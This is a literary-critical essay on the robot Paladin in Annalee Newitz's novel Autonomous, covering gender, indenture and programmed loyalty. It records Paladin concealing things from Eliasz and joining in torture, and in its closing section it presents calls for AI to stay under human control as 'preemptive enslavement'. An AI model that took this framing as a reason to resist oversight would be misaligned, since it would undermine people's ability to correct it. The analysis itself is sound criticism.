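# Gender, consent and programmed desire in Annalee Newitz's robot character Paladin

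## The novel and the relationship between Paladin and Eliasz

*Autonomous* (Tor Books, September 2017) is a science fiction novel by the American writer and science journalist Annalee Newitz, who co-founded io9, a website about science and science fiction. It was Newitz's first novel and won the 2018 Lambda Literary Award for science fiction, fantasy and horror, which goes to work on LGBTQ themes. One of its two main characters is Paladin, a newly built military robot that a government legally owns. Paladin and Eliasz, a human agent, are partners on a mission and become lovers. Paladin has no gender. The narrator uses "he" for Paladin until a little past the middle of the book and "she" from then on, after Paladin agrees to the change for Eliasz's sake.

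Newitz told the science fiction magazine Lightspeed that the story began with Paladin. A visit to an earthquake laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, inspired the robot. Researchers there used huge actuators, the motors that move a machine's parts, to bend and twist pieces of buildings. In a note to io9 readers at the start of Gizmodo's *An Exclusive Excerpt From io9 Co-Founder Annalee Newitz's New Novel, Autonomous*, Newitz recalled wondering what it would be like to have actuators for limbs, and whether grit in the joints would hurt. In the scene that introduces Paladin, the robot feels pain from sand in its joints.

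### Indenture in 2144

By 2144 large economic coalitions have replaced nation-states. They include the African Federation and the Free Trade Zone, which covers most of North America. Drug patents last longer than a human life, and the International Property Coalition (IPC) enforces them across borders. Its agents execute pirates without trial (El-Mohtar, *In A Future Ruled By Big Pharma, A Robot Tentatively Explores Freedom*).

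In the novel, a company or government can own a person through indenture, which on paper lasts for a limited term. Late in the book, Paladin reads about the history of indenture in a passage reproduced in FoAM's *Autonomous*, a page of reading notes. Robots that could move about intelligently emerged in the 2050s, and IPC law let the companies that built them offset the cost by keeping ownership for up to ten years. Courts later recognised human rights in any artificial being whose intelligence matched or exceeded a human's, but ownership remained legal. The Human Rights Indenture Laws set out the rights of indentured robots and, after a decade of litigation, gave humans the right to enter indenture too. The argument was that if a company could own a being equal to a human, it could also own a human.

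That reasoning switches justifications between robots and humans. A robot owes its term because someone paid to build it. Opponents of human indenture in the novel point out that nobody pays to manufacture a human, so there is no cost to recover. Human indenture is justified by equality instead. In his Strange Horizons review, Niall Harrison calls the whole arrangement slavery that grew out of the worst present-day employment practices and a perverted idea of equal rights.

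The novel sets ten years as the legal maximum for Paladin's service, although Mandelo (2017), in *Degrees of Ownership*, gives it as the minimum. Paladin still expects that the wait could last twenty years, and that death will probably come first. Most owners manage to extend the term, as Nussbaum observes in *A Political History of the Future*, and few robots outlive it. A robot that completes the term receives an autonomy key, which gives it control of its own mind, and becomes autonomous, a person whom nobody owns. Paladin badly wants to live that long. This urge to survive is programmed, and it is also the trait that makes a robot "human-equivalent" and so deserving of autonomy.

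Humans fare no better than robots under indenture. The trade centres on Las Vegas, a cluster of domes where companies process, train and contract out people. Most coalitions forbid indenture from birth, Harrison writes, but many ignore violations, and the indenture of children is legal. Poor families sell toddlers to indenture schools, whose managers train them to obey. Anyone who gets out still needs a franchise, a form of citizenship that must be bought. Larrodera-Arcega (2025) explains in *Transgressing the Code of Desire* that a person without one cannot own property, apply for jobs or go to school, and easily falls back into indenture.

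### Two pairs and two points of view

The plot of Newitz's *Autonomous* (2017) is a manhunt, with a pair of characters on each side. Jack Chen, a synthetic biologist turned pirate, lives on a submarine, copies patented medicines and gives them to people who can't pay. To raise money she copies Zacuity, a pill that makes work intensely pleasurable, and some of the people who take it work themselves to death. Her copy accurately reproduces the addictive ingredients that the manufacturer, Zaxy, put in the original. Early in the book Jack kills a thief who has boarded the submarine and locks up his companion, whom she takes for a battered robot. In the third chapter she goes back to see whether she can repair it and finds a young man asleep, with a number branded on his neck. He calls himself Threezed, after the last two characters of the brand, and he stays with her and becomes her lover.

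The agents hunting her are Eliasz and Paladin. Eliasz used to be an indenture enforcement officer in Las Vegas. Nussbaum notes that loopholes and corruption there often left him standing by while dealers sold children illegally. According to Mandelo, he grew up inside the indenture system, in surroundings that punished sexuality. Paladin is three months old and takes up the space of two large humans. The robot has guns in the chest and shields that fold across the back. The only biological part is a human brain deep in the torso. Paladin's job is to protect Eliasz while he gathers information.

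In the novel, Paladin belongs to the African Federation, and the mission begins on the first day of the robot's indenture. Mandelo's review instead describes Paladin as indentured to the IPC. The confusion probably arises because Paladin works for the IPC, which authorises the hunt and has one of its liaisons brief the two agents at a Federation base.

Larrodera-Arcega describes a third-person narrator who alternates by chapter between Jack's perspective and Paladin's, sometimes going back over the same stretch of time. The reader therefore follows the love affair through Paladin's senses. Paladin samples Eliasz's blood on contact and monitors his heart rate, so the narration describes his pulse and blood chemistry often but his thoughts very little. Nussbaum mentions a chapter in which Eliasz broods on his years in Las Vegas, but his side of the relationship appears much later. Harrison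 remarks on how late this comes, and the passage he quotes from inside Eliasz's head is on page 285 of a book of about 300. Until then, the reader learns what Eliasz feels for Paladin mostly through what Paladin can infer from his body and from what he says.

### From the first briefing to Mars

Paladin and Eliasz meet in July 2144 at Camp Tunisia, the Federation base, in a chapter that the radio programme Science Friday published as Newitz's *A Robot Trains For War*. Earlier that day, Paladin's technician shot off the robot's right arm in a training exercise, then cheerfully printed a new one. At the briefing, Eliasz calls Jack a terrorist. Fang, a more experienced robot, replies that the charge was conspiracy to commit property damage. Eliasz says it still sounds like terrorism to him, looks straight at Paladin and asks if he agrees. Nobody has ever looked at Paladin as though he might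 have an opinion. He knows nothing about the politics and feels no urge to find out. "How could he look at Eliasz and say no?" the narrator asks, and Paladin agrees.

Later they go to a shooting range to test Paladin's weapons. Harrison and Sönmez Demir's *Gendering Robotic Bodies in Ian McEwan's Machines Like Me and Annalee Newitz's Autonomous* (2023) both quote from the scene. Eliasz, on Paladin's back, rests his hands on the robot's guns and tells him which parts of a target house to destroy. Paladin can sense every change in Eliasz's body and notices that Eliasz is aroused, but he decides not to mention it and lets Eliasz believe that he sensed nothing.

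Paladin eventually raises the matter, more than twenty pages later judging by Sönmez Demir's page references, when he asks whether he needs to learn about human sexuality. Eliasz replies that he knows nothing about that and, using a slur, that he isn't gay.

Paladin doesn't recognise the word. He looks it up, finds the results unsatisfying and consults Fang, who tells him that Eliasz has mistaken a robot for a human man. Paladin also searches the public network for robots in his own position, but finds almost nothing once he has filtered out fiction and the sex industry. The extracts in FoAM give the reasons. Manufacturers don't design military robots for sex with humans. Non-disclosure agreements usually bar the indentured from posting in public, and social convention also discourages it. Few military robots become autonomous, and none of those has written about the subject. Harrison finds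 some of this research very funny, such as when Paladin gives a fifth of his processing power to looking up sexual terms and reserves the rest for blowing things up. But the lack of results follows from indenture, because any robot who could have told Paladin what to expect from a human partner was probably under orders to keep quiet.

The trail leads to Casablanca, where Eliasz works undercover. He leaves a party drugged, and Paladin has to carry him to their lodging. Eliasz asks him to come to bed and says it will be all right this once. Paladin objects, repeating what Eliasz had told him about it being wrong for two men to lie together. Eliasz insists, and Paladin lies down. Paladin has no genitals or sexual programming, and he takes part by reading the molecular changes in Eliasz's body as the man's euphoria rises and fades.

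The next day, on learning that Paladin's brain came from a woman, Eliasz asks whether he should start saying "she", and Paladin accepts. Mandelo reverses the order, with the sexual relationship beginning only after the new pronoun. That can't be right, because in the text that Sönmez Demir quotes, Paladin hopes, while considering the question, that Eliasz might touch him again as he had "last night". Paladin is also still "him" in a sexual scene that Larrodera-Arcega quotes. The order affects how one reads Eliasz, because he has already slept with a robot he thinks of as male while under the influence of a drug, and the new pronoun lets him continue sober.

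The mission then sends Eliasz to Las Vegas and Paladin to Vancouver, where she works undercover among autonomous robots, with a temporary autonomy key to maintain her disguise. For the first time she can inspect her own programs, and she finds the software behind her attachment to Eliasz. The Federation still owns her, and she keeps looking for Jack. She also gets to know Bug, a robot activist. Splice Today's *Annalee Newitz's Autonomous is a Success* describes a conversation just after Paladin has killed a human and thereby rescued a robot graduate student called Actin from his thesis advisor. Bug wants to get Actin an autonomy key, but Actin would rather find another advisor and finish the thesis.

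Once they are back together, Paladin and Eliasz trace Jack to a laboratory in Saskatoon, where her former lover Krish Patel works. Eliasz tortures Krish until he learns where Jack has gone, then kills him. Nussbaum points out that the pair torture and murder potential informants several times in the book, and that Eliasz likes the IPC because no red tape stops him from "helping people".

Paladin and Eliasz catch up with Jack in Moose Jaw, a small city in Saskatchewan. Threezed comes to Jack's aid with Med, an autonomous robot and drug researcher who has helped develop a treatment for Zacuity addiction. The two storylines merge here, and the point of view alternates between them. Med destroys Paladin's human brain. She also shoots Eliasz with a virus from a failed hair-removal experiment, which turns him into something like a werewolf. Eliasz has a chance to kill Jack. He thinks, "He had a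 choice. Or maybe he didn't," and goes to Paladin instead.

Larrodera-Arcega traces the decision to the sight of Threezed, an indentured man whom the supposed enemy has treated well, which makes Eliasz realise that he has an indentured robot he could still save. Harrison attributes the decision to love, which is strongly felt but never much examined, and reads the second half of the thought as a reminder that free humans aren't perfectly autonomous either. The two readings are compatible, and both depend on the narrator finally showing the reader Eliasz's thoughts very near the end of the novel.

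Paladin survives but loses the brain, which she had used to process faces. She can no longer recognise people or read their expressions, so Mandelo calls her a disabled veteran. Eliasz had always thought the brain made Paladin a woman, but he tells her after its loss that she is still "the most amazing woman I have ever known".

Eliasz has also ended Paladin's indenture. He buys out her contract before she has served her term or earned her release, and tells her only after the purchase has gone through. He says he can't stand the idea of the woman he loves not being autonomous. Sönmez Demir, Mandelo and Larrodera-Arcega agree that he buys the contract. Larrodera-Arcega adds that the purchase removes Paladin's data from the Federation's control, which the temporary key in Vancouver had not done.

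The couple leave the IPC and set off for Mars, where a human and a robot can live together with less trouble. On Earth the indenture system continues and Zaxy escapes almost unharmed. Jack returns to her projects, and Threezed enrols in college and gets his first job as a free man. Paladin is fairly sure that Eliasz still sees her in human terms, but she goes with him. Sönmez Demir quotes Paladin's reflection in the closing pages that Eliasz may never understand why those terms don't apply to robots.

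## Why Paladin becomes "she"

Humans call Paladin "he" before they give the robot a name. In Newitz's world, people gender robots by their behavior and work, often ignoring anatomy, so an armoured military robot is almost always "he". Robots attach very little meaning to pronouns, and most answer to whichever one their human administrators use, though some autonomous robots prefer to pick their own.

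People treat real robots in much the same way. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Gendering Robots* (2023) uses Paladin to illustrate two decades of research on how humans and robots interact. People presume a gender even for robots that don't look human. They judge the gender of humanlike robots by cues such as shoulder-to-hip ratio, and they are more comfortable when a "male" robot does "male" tasks. Paladin is a massive humanoid with a combat job, so people were always likely to call the robot "he".

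### The question and the answer

The pronoun "he" becomes a problem only because of Eliasz, who wants Paladin but assumes that a strong military robot must be male. Fantasy Literature points out that he grew up in a culture with rigid sex roles. The human brain in Paladin's torso came from a dead female soldier, which lets him think of Paladin as female.

Accounts differ on how Eliasz learns that the brain came from a woman. Mandelo writes in *Degrees of Ownership* that Eliasz finds out and then asks whether he may say "she". In Larrodera-Arcega's account, Paladin realises that Eliasz would be willing to have a relationship if the brain were a woman's, and so decides to tell him that it was. Mary, a Goodreads reviewer, also writes that Paladin discovers the donor's sex and reveals it. If they are right, Paladin prompted Eliasz's question and is doing more than giving in to a request.

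Paladin's motive is fairly clear. He hopes for more of what happened the night before and, as Mary explains, reasons that Eliasz probably won't sleep with a "he". Harrison's review in Strange Horizons credits Paladin with recognising both the likely effect of the new pronoun and the possibility that the choice isn't free. But Harrison places the second recognition too early, because the line quoted to support it mentions gdoggie and masterluv, two of the programs that make Paladin want to please, and Paladin doesn't find those until Vancouver. On the day of the question, Paladin knows what "she" will make possible but can't yet inspect the software that makes him want it.

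After the change, Sönmez Demir writes, people accept Paladin as a woman and she complies with the social expectations of femininity. Larrodera-Arcega reports instead that the other humans still call her "he", which would make Eliasz the only one whose view has changed. Paladin also does little afterwards that seems feminine. She keeps the same job and goes on hunting Jack. Lena, another Goodreads reader, parodied the episode as a blue robot swapping its shell for a pink one, but Paladin keeps the same armoured body.

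### The dead soldier's brain

Eliasz believes he has discovered that Paladin is female. According to Mary, he tells Paladin during sex that he must have known it subconsciously. Much later, he touches the armour over her brain and says that her feelings must come from "the real you, in here".

Larrodera-Arcega traces this idea to an old view of the human being in which only the mind matters, not the body. Applied to Paladin, the idea oddly makes a dead stranger the source of Paladin's self. It also exempts humans, since nobody seems to think that implants change who an augmented human like Eliasz essentially is. Larrodera-Arcega argues that Eliasz needs the idea because it lets him reconcile his desire for a body he regards as male with his own homophobia.

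Before Eliasz asks his question, Paladin has already heard reasons not to treat the brain as evidence of gender. Robots at the Kagu Robotics Foundry, where Paladin came online, called the brain "an advertising gimmick" that had no real function and made humans think the robot was vulnerable. Someone else tells Paladin that the brain is only a device for recognising faces, that the robot could operate almost as well without it, and that it no more reveals an essential gender than Paladin's arm reveals that he is secretly a squid.

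Writer of Minds' *Book Review* (2026) describes the brain as a co-processor for recognising faces and interpreting expressions of emotion, which some characters naively mistake for the seat of Paladin's personality. The ending supports this description. Paladin loses both abilities with the brain, so the foundry robots were wrong to say that it did nothing. But she keeps her memories and her attachment to Eliasz, and the narrator still calls her "she".

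Eliasz also keeps calling Paladin "she" after the donor's brain is destroyed, which is awkward for his theory. If the brain had made Paladin a woman, its destruction should have sent him back to "he", or at least worried him. The reviewer for the trade magazine Kirkus Reviews calls his insistence that the "obviously genderless" Paladin is female "deluded", and his reasoning is hard to defend against that charge. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Autonomous* is milder, describing an attraction mixed up with "misinterpretations of Paladin's gender". Still, Eliasz asked Paladin's permission to say "she", which he wouldn't have needed if he had been certain that the brain settled the matter. He let Paladin decide on the pronoun, even though he asked because he thought the brain determined Paladin's gender.

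### Pleasing a partner

Newitz discussed the change in Recursor.tv's *Sci-fi Author Annalee Newitz*, an interview given after the novel won its Lambda award. The interviewer mentioned readers who had complained that Paladin seems to adopt a gender to please Eliasz. Newitz was glad of this reaction, which they had intended. They said that Paladin took the pronoun for "pragmatic reasons" and that the relationship is a lot like a first love affair, in which you change yourself to please someone because that person is "really hot". Newitz also said, "Paladin doesn't change at all, but our perceptions of her might." They called Paladin nonbinary, and added that Paladin has no gender at all and uses gender only as a tool for communicating with people.

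These remarks are hard to reconcile, because someone who changes to please a first boyfriend does change, while Paladin supposedly doesn't. The comparison works if Paladin changes something outward, a form of address, and Newitz's usage suggests that they see it that way. In the 2017 interview with Lightspeed, they called Paladin "he". In Literary Hub's *Annalee Newitz is Imagining the Future of Work*, they used both "her" and "he" for Paladin in a single sentence.

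In the Literary Hub interview, Newitz also says that Paladin has erotic and romantic feelings, keeps hearing from humans that gender has something to do with them, and can't see why anyone would think so. Like a confused human, Paladin goes online to find out what gender is. Newitz hoped this would let readers consider gender as an abstract idea, apart from how humans experience it.

Mandelo found the result uncomfortably familiar. He suspects that several nonbinary readers will recognise giving up their own comfort for a partner's by accepting a pronoun or a perception that doesn't quite fit. Paladin's situation closely resembles theirs, except that she doesn't much mind either pronoun, while the wrong one can hurt a human each time someone uses it. Her loss is instead that the pronoun helps to keep Eliasz from understanding that human terms don't apply to her.

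Paladin protects Eliasz's illusions in other ways too. Writer of Minds mentions that he kisses her on the part of her head that looks most like a mouth. She can't feel it because she has no sensors there, but she doesn't have the heart to tell him. Splice Today asks whether the choices Paladin makes to ease things for Eliasz are right, and fair to him. The worry is reasonable, because although Eliasz came up with the theory about the brain himself, Paladin knew what the brain was for and let him go on believing it.

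The Frumious Consortium's *Autonomous by Annalee Newitz* is more critical of the couple. The reviewer admires the portrait of a robot who doesn't particularly care about gender, but objects that Paladin shapes her identity primarily to please a "homophobic boyfriend" and finds it unhealthy for her to let him make assumptions about her that suit his bigoted view of the world. Mary makes a similar complaint on Goodreads. She concedes that a childhood bully's anti-gay slur may explain Eliasz's sensitivity, but objects that he never realises as an adult that there is nothing wrong with being gay or bisexual. She also dislikes how the novel presents Paladin's decision as her first real moment of agency, when Paladin makes it because a "he" can't have Eliasz and a "she" can.

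In 2018, Avery Delany, a trans reader who had looked forward to a gay romance between a man and a robot, called the book homophobic and transphobic. On the same site, a reviewer named Philip argues that a homophobic character doesn't make a book homophobic, just as including a murderer doesn't mean a book endorses murder. He adds that Newitz belongs to the LGBTQ community and has a trans partner, the novelist Charlie Jane Anders.

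Philip's first point is sound, and Newitz's remarks to Recursor.tv support it, because Newitz meant readers to feel uneasy. The biographical point proves little about the text. Neither point answers Mary's objection to the ending, in which Eliasz gets a happy future with Paladin without having to give up his belief that he needed her to be a woman.

### Whether "she" becomes Paladin's own

Nearly everyone agrees that Paladin first accepts "she" for Eliasz's sake, but they disagree about whether a label she took on to please someone else can become her own if she later endorses it. Barnes & Noble's *Autonomous Is a Dangerously Addictive Science Fiction Debut* leaves open whether Paladin's agreement is a function of programming or "a real acquiescence".

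Larrodera-Arcega, a researcher at the University of Zaragoza who reads the novel through queer theory, argues that "she" does become Paladin's own word. In her view, an indentured robot can't have a preference of this kind because its programs make it want to please whoever has power over it. The temporary autonomy key changes that. In Vancouver, Paladin reopens her memories one at a time and saves them again with notes on the programs that shaped each experience. Larrodera-Arcega holds that Paladin reclaims her pronoun as part of this work, so that "she" now expresses her autonomy. This is also how Larrodera-Arcega explains why the narrator keeps using "she" after the brain is gone.

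Larrodera-Arcega's argument draws on the American philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that repeated acts create a gender instead of expressing one that was already there. Sönmez Demir also starts from Butler, but argues that humans can't leave their human-centred outlook behind and compel robots to perform gender roles just as society compels people to. In this view, Paladin's "she" is one more case of compliance. Larrodera-Arcega doesn't deny the compulsion, but she thinks that repeating an act in new circumstances can change its meaning, and that being able to read one's own programs is a new circumstance.

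Vancouver is a good place to test whether Paladin uses "she" only for Eliasz, because he isn't there. She is living among autonomous robots, a group in which some choose their own pronouns, and she could have dropped the word, but the narrator still calls her "she". However, Mandelo observes that Paladin refers to herself as "she" once Eliasz begins to, so her usage is the same before and after she gets the key. The notes she adds to her memories are about programs and don't mention pronouns. She also doesn't mind what anyone calls her, which gives her little reason to switch back, so she may be keeping the word out of indifference.

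The end of the book doesn't settle Paladin's motive either. By then nobody owns her, and she has locked her memories with a key she generated herself. But Eliasz is beside her again and still thinks of her as a woman, so she may be keeping the pronoun to please him.

In a footnote, Larrodera-Arcega makes a more modest claim that fits these scenes better. She grants that "she" doesn't capture robots' lack of intrinsic gender, but says it does capture Paladin's experience of living in a world where others will inevitably gender her. Most people get their names from someone else, and the names become theirs through use. Paladin's pronoun could become hers in the same way without making her a woman. This is compatible with Newitz's description of gender as a tool, because a tool can belong to its user. But Larrodera-Arcega describes a transformation in Paladin, and Newitz says there wasn't one.

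### Paladin as a transgender character

Several writers read Paladin's whole story, not only her change of pronoun, as a transgender one. Barry (2023), in *All Hail the Trans Cyborg*, treats her as an analogy of "trans becoming". In Barry's reading, she has no gender, others inscribe one on her, and her experience illustrates how gender both belongs to a body and is something done to it. Acadia (2026), in *Stripped down to the glittering nodes*, pairs *Autonomous* with Chi Ta-wei's novel *The Membranes* and finds that both present future intelligence as transgender and transhuman. The essay also explores the changing relation between brain and body, a theme that fits Paladin, who loses her brain and remains herself. *Robotics Through Science Fiction* states that Paladin "becomes transgender" on the way to full autonomy.

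The best evidence for reading Paladin as transgender is independent of Eliasz: humans assigned the robot "he" at the very start, based on the look of its body and the work they had planned for it, and the pronoun described nothing in the robot. "Transgender" usually describes people whose gender identity differs from the one others assigned them at birth, and many people also use it for those who have no gender. In that broad sense, Paladin is transgender from the first chapter, while the narrator still says "he". Eliasz's belief that the body contains a true sex is also applied to humans. Larrodera-Arcega argues that Newitz is showing how absurd this belief is and what violence trans and nonbinary people experience because of it.

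The pronoun change fits trans experience much less well. Trans people generally ask for a new pronoun because the old one misdescribes them. Here Eliasz asks for the change, for his own reasons, and neither "he" nor "she" describes Paladin. The Frumious Consortium's reviewer makes this objection to a passage about transgender identity towards the end of the novel, which they found weird and "crammed onto" a situation where it wasn't relevant. The reviewer argues that Paladin's change has nothing to do with her sense of self, and was "deeply uncomfortable" with seeing it equated with the challenges that transgender people face.

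The late passage shows that the comparison is Newitz's own, not one that critics brought to the book. It comes after Paladin has had the chance to examine her own mind, so it may be about what "she" has come to mean to her rather than why she first said yes. But that first yes would be a gender transition only if Paladin discovered that "she" had been true of her all along. Only Eliasz believes that, and he believes it because of a brain she no longer has.

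## What was installed in Paladin, and what autonomy changes

Newitz based Paladin's mind on Unix, a family of operating systems, as they told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast Mindscape in 2018. A Unix computer gives ordinary users limited permissions and reserves full control for an administrator account called root. Paladin starts with the equivalent of an ordinary account. The narrator calls him a user of his own consciousness who lacks "owner privileges" and so feels many things without knowing why.

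All indentured robots know that their minds run programs designed to inspire loyalty, and that they can't read or control them. Knowing this doesn't tell Paladin which of his feelings the programs cause. Early in the mission, he is sure that something he wants is his "true desire" and not just an indenture algorithm weighting his decisions. He is less sure by page 128, in a passage that Bureau42's *Novel Review* quotes. Paladin has just replayed Eliasz's denial that he is gay for the 716th time. He wonders whether Eliasz has mistaken him for something he isn't, the way the sprinkler system at a solar farm would pair with any device that looked like a moisture sensor. Then he wonders whether his own feelings might be an illusion too. He knows that software is supposed to make him loyal, but not whether it is also supposed to make him care this much about small changes in Eliasz's body.

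Paladin's feeling for Eliasz might be programmed. His job is to protect Eliasz, and a bodyguard who cares about his partner's pulse will probably notice trouble sooner. But Paladin can't check whether the feeling was installed, and he can't tell from the feeling itself. His programmed urge to survive is just as hard to judge from the inside. It leaves him no choice but to fight for his life, yet Newitz writes that to Paladin, "It felt like hope."

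### gdoggie, masterluv and objeta

Paladin receives a temporary autonomy key for the Vancouver mission, which finally lets her examine her own programs. Larrodera-Arcega quotes the passage in which she finds the attachment programs. One called gdoggie is guiding her reactions to Eliasz, and another, masterluv, is a "buggy app". The last, objeta, is a huge block of code that takes up a lot of memory and seems to be triggering her desire, which the narrator then calls her love.

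Newitz joked to Lightspeed that botadmins, the technicians who maintain robots' minds, have a terrible sense of humour when they name software. The names gdoggie and masterluv are plainly jokes, and objeta is probably a pun on *objet petit a*, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's term for the unattainable thing that causes desire.

With the key, Paladin could change these programs. In Vancouver she mainly annotates her memories instead, and a pattern slowly emerges, but she seems to leave the programs in place. A little later, she thinks that Bug, the robot activist, would say there is no choice in slavery and no true love in a mind "running apps like gdoggie and masterluv". The narrator adds, "But they were all that Paladin had." Here "they" could mean the apps, or the choices and love that Bug would dismiss, but the apps still seem to be running in either case.

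Newitz suggested one reason a robot might hesitate to delete such a program. They told Carroll that a robot's therapist would have to be a programmer or even a hacker, because the same program might both do something the robot needs and make her fall for men who are bad for her. If objeta also does something Paladin needs, she could lose more than her interest in Eliasz by deleting it.

Larrodera-Arcega argues that the key ends the compulsion but leaves the feelings. She also finds desires that nobody programmed, such as what Paladin feels when Eliasz looks at her or calls her "buddy", and describes them as a leak from the programs. This is plausible, since buggy software often does things its makers never planned, but the desires would still be effects of the software. As long as the programs run, Paladin can't find out what she would feel without them. Marion Deeds, who reviewed the novel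 for Fantasy Literature, writes that Paladin is left to decide whether the feelings are real. Deeds adds that Paladin is beginning to doubt the relationship by the end, and that the freedom to make bad choices is part of autonomy.

### The owner's copy of the key

Even with the temporary key, Paladin doesn't control her memories. The African Federation stores them in its cloud, where any botadmin can read and edit them. The Federation also keeps a copy of the key that decrypts them, in case she goes rogue. Her next memory sync could erase her past. Paladin's notes on the attachment programs are part of those memories, so the Federation could make her forget what she found without changing the programs.

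Owners control robots' bodies as well. Fang warns Paladin not to get too attached to hers, because the Federation finds it easier to move an existing robot into a new body than to build another robot. Strangers can also take control of robots. In one scene, Threezed reaches into the bodies of two robots and takes over their command interfaces, delighted that "Nobody ever resets the defaults."

Newitz told Recursor.tv that they used this access to explore the psychological experience of being property, including what a person is allowed to think. They also wanted to show how much of a person's identity depends on privacy. Humans take it for granted that they can think without someone listening in. Paladin first has that experience late in the novel, when she encrypts her memories with a new key and the Federation's copy stops working. A "profound silence" settles around the edges of her mind.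 She realises that autonomy requires privacy as well as root access to the programs that shaped her desires.

### Root access and growing up

Newitz gave Lightspeed a narrower definition of autonomy in 2017, calling it "more like a password or a key" than a program. It gives a robot root access to its own consciousness, so it can modify its programs or download new ones. Newitz compared the change to growing up, when children who believe almost everything their parents say become young adults who look for other sources of information and start to question what they have heard.

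In the same interview, Newitz said that culture, drugs and stereotypes program humans just as easily as code programs robots, and that humans find it much harder to break free. An autonomous robot can tweak her programs, but an autonomous human can't easily get rid of a trauma. As an example, Newitz told Carroll that nobody with a religious upbringing can look into their own mind, find a program called "Catholic church" and remove it.

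If everyone is programmed in some way, being programmed is a poor reason to dismiss someone's opinions. Newitz applies this to Med, the drug researcher, who has been autonomous since her creation. Med grew up with parents at a robotics laboratory. Some roboticists in the novel believe that autonomous robots need family ties and a childhood to try out different identities. Newitz guesses that Med's human colleagues have repeatedly asked her whether she is "really" autonomous, and whether her opinions count when programs helped her form them. Newitz calls such questions microaggressions. The colleagues presumably don't ask each other whether their upbringing disqualifies their opinions. The same question would be reasonable in Paladin's case, though, because her programs exist to make her feel what her owner needs her to feel.

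The comparison with parents also weakens here. Parents try to shape what their children believe and love, so deliberate shaping doesn't set Paladin apart. But most parents are at least partly trying to benefit the child, and they can't sell the child, read its thoughts or delete its memories. Children also don't need anyone's permission to doubt their parents. Paladin can wonder about her feelings without a key, as she does on page 128, but she can't inspect their causes until someone gives her one.

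When Carroll doubted that an AI unable to reprogram itself could really think at a human level, Newitz largely agreed, comparing such a mind to a person who had suffered horrible abuse, or a cult victim, who had never been allowed to make choices. The indenture schools in the novel, which deliberately train children to obey for profit, produce people in roughly this position. The narrator observes that a robot can at least earn its way out and upgrade itself, while "there was no autonomy key that could undo a childhood like that". Newitz also says that humans are worse off than robots in trying to undo what others did to them. But the training doesn't always work. Nussbaum points to Threezed as evidence that nobody can program the personhood out of someone, and Jack comes to see Threezed's sarcasm as a weapon that has kept his mind intact.

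The reviewer at Writer of Minds asks why robots would want autonomy at all. Buyers would find the wish inconvenient, so no manufacturer would install it deliberately. If Paladin can turn off gdoggie, what part of her decides to, and why didn't the designers make that part want to keep it on? The programmed urge to survive in the novel is a partial answer, but a robot could want to live without wanting to be free. The question also applies to humans, since a teenager who rejects her parents' religion judges it by values that she got from somewhere too.

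The reviewer's own answer draws on today's large language models, which developers train on large amounts of human writing and then steer towards better answers using people's ratings. Paladin's underlying mind might have learned to want freedom from human data in the same way, and the manufacturer might have added apps like gdoggie afterwards to control it. The reviewer says that none of this is in the book, but Newitz made a similar point to Lightspeed, saying that algorithms absorb the prejudices of the people who supply their data and that this is why the novel's robots are "just as confused and neurotic as humans". The analogy fits the apps less well. The reviewer describes training on human ratings as a filter on top of the model, but it usually changes the model itself, so there would be no separate file like objeta to find and delete.

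### Zacuity

The productivity drug Zacuity gives humans a programmed desire too. Med works out that it reduces the number of receptors for dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, in two parts of the brain. This interferes with decision-making and addicts users to whatever they were doing when they took the pill.

The drug therefore creates a craving whose object depends on circumstances. Paladin's attachment programs may work in a similar way. Larrodera-Arcega writes that they force her to serve and idolise those she has worked with. If so, Paladin might have fallen in love with a different partner, and Eliasz was simply the one she met on the first day of her indenture.

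International law in the novel bans addictive ingredients in productivity drugs. Zaxy sells Zacuity anyway because, as Nussbaum explains, it expects employers to value the extra output too much to complain. Zaxy has to hide that it makes free workers crave their jobs, but loyalty programs that do something similar to indentured robots are standard.

Unlike Paladin, the workers who take Zacuity agree to it. Jack defends selling her copies of the drug by telling a friend that people want it. But she also admits that it is "kind of a necessity", because people who don't take it may not find work when they compete for jobs with people who do.

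Newitz told HuffPost in *The Price of Freedom* (2017) that when inventing Zacuity they had thought a lot about Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, in which slaveholders use a virus to make people obsessed with their work. Newitz also consulted neuroscientists, who said that a drug like Zacuity could work and was "so evil". Many readers have told Newitz they would like to try it.

Med's cure, Retcon, steers the brain away from its memory of the drug's reward and links life before the addiction to the present. After taking it, addicted employees of a company called Quick Build suddenly want to go cycling and play with their children, and no longer want to work there. Larrodera-Arcega adds that people who had taken the drug for longer, under their employers' supervision, are left physically revolted by anything to do with their old work. So Retcon does more than restore their earlier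 preferences. It also works by changing what people remember, which a botadmin can do to Paladin too. Paladin, however, gets to keep her memories and add an explanation to them.

### The open letter on AI

Newitz told Lightspeed that they wanted to write about what could happen if people followed the advice in an open letter from "Elon Musk and his friends". As Newitz described it, the advice was to build AI so that "we control their every move and thought".

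Newitz didn't name the letter, but it was probably *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on 11 January, although the institute's page for the letter now carries an October date. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists Musk among the signatories. George Dvorsky, a contributing editor at Newitz's site, io9, also signed the letter.

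The letter is much milder than Newitz's description. The signatories recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They don't mention controlling thoughts or discuss AI that might have feelings. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, quotes a similar aim about behaviour from the research document attached to the letter, that autonomous systems should "robustly behave as intended".

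Newitz's version makes more sense as a description of what the letter's demand would mean for someone like Paladin. A person who must always do what an owner wants is a slave, even though a tool that does what its owner wants is working properly. One way to guarantee a person's obedience is to install the right desires.

Musk signed another open letter from the Future of Life Institute in July 2015, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter mentions control, and Paladin is a military robot, but the signatories wanted to stop such weapons, not dictate what they think. Newitz may have been thinking of Musk's public statements as well. Newitz told HuffPost that Musk and others were calling for extreme limits on AI to prevent it from destroying humanity, and said this could be called "preemptive enslavement".

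Neither letter can have prompted the novel. Newitz said in the same Lightspeed interview that they began it in 2010, and told Gizmodo that the idea for Paladin came from the earthquake laboratory. A letter could have influenced the revision, though. Newitz told Carroll that they put aside a bad first draft to write a nonfiction book, and that Paladin changed more than any other character in the major revision. The title *Autonomous* also came very late, after Newitz had considered *Pirate vs. Robot* and *The Addictions*.

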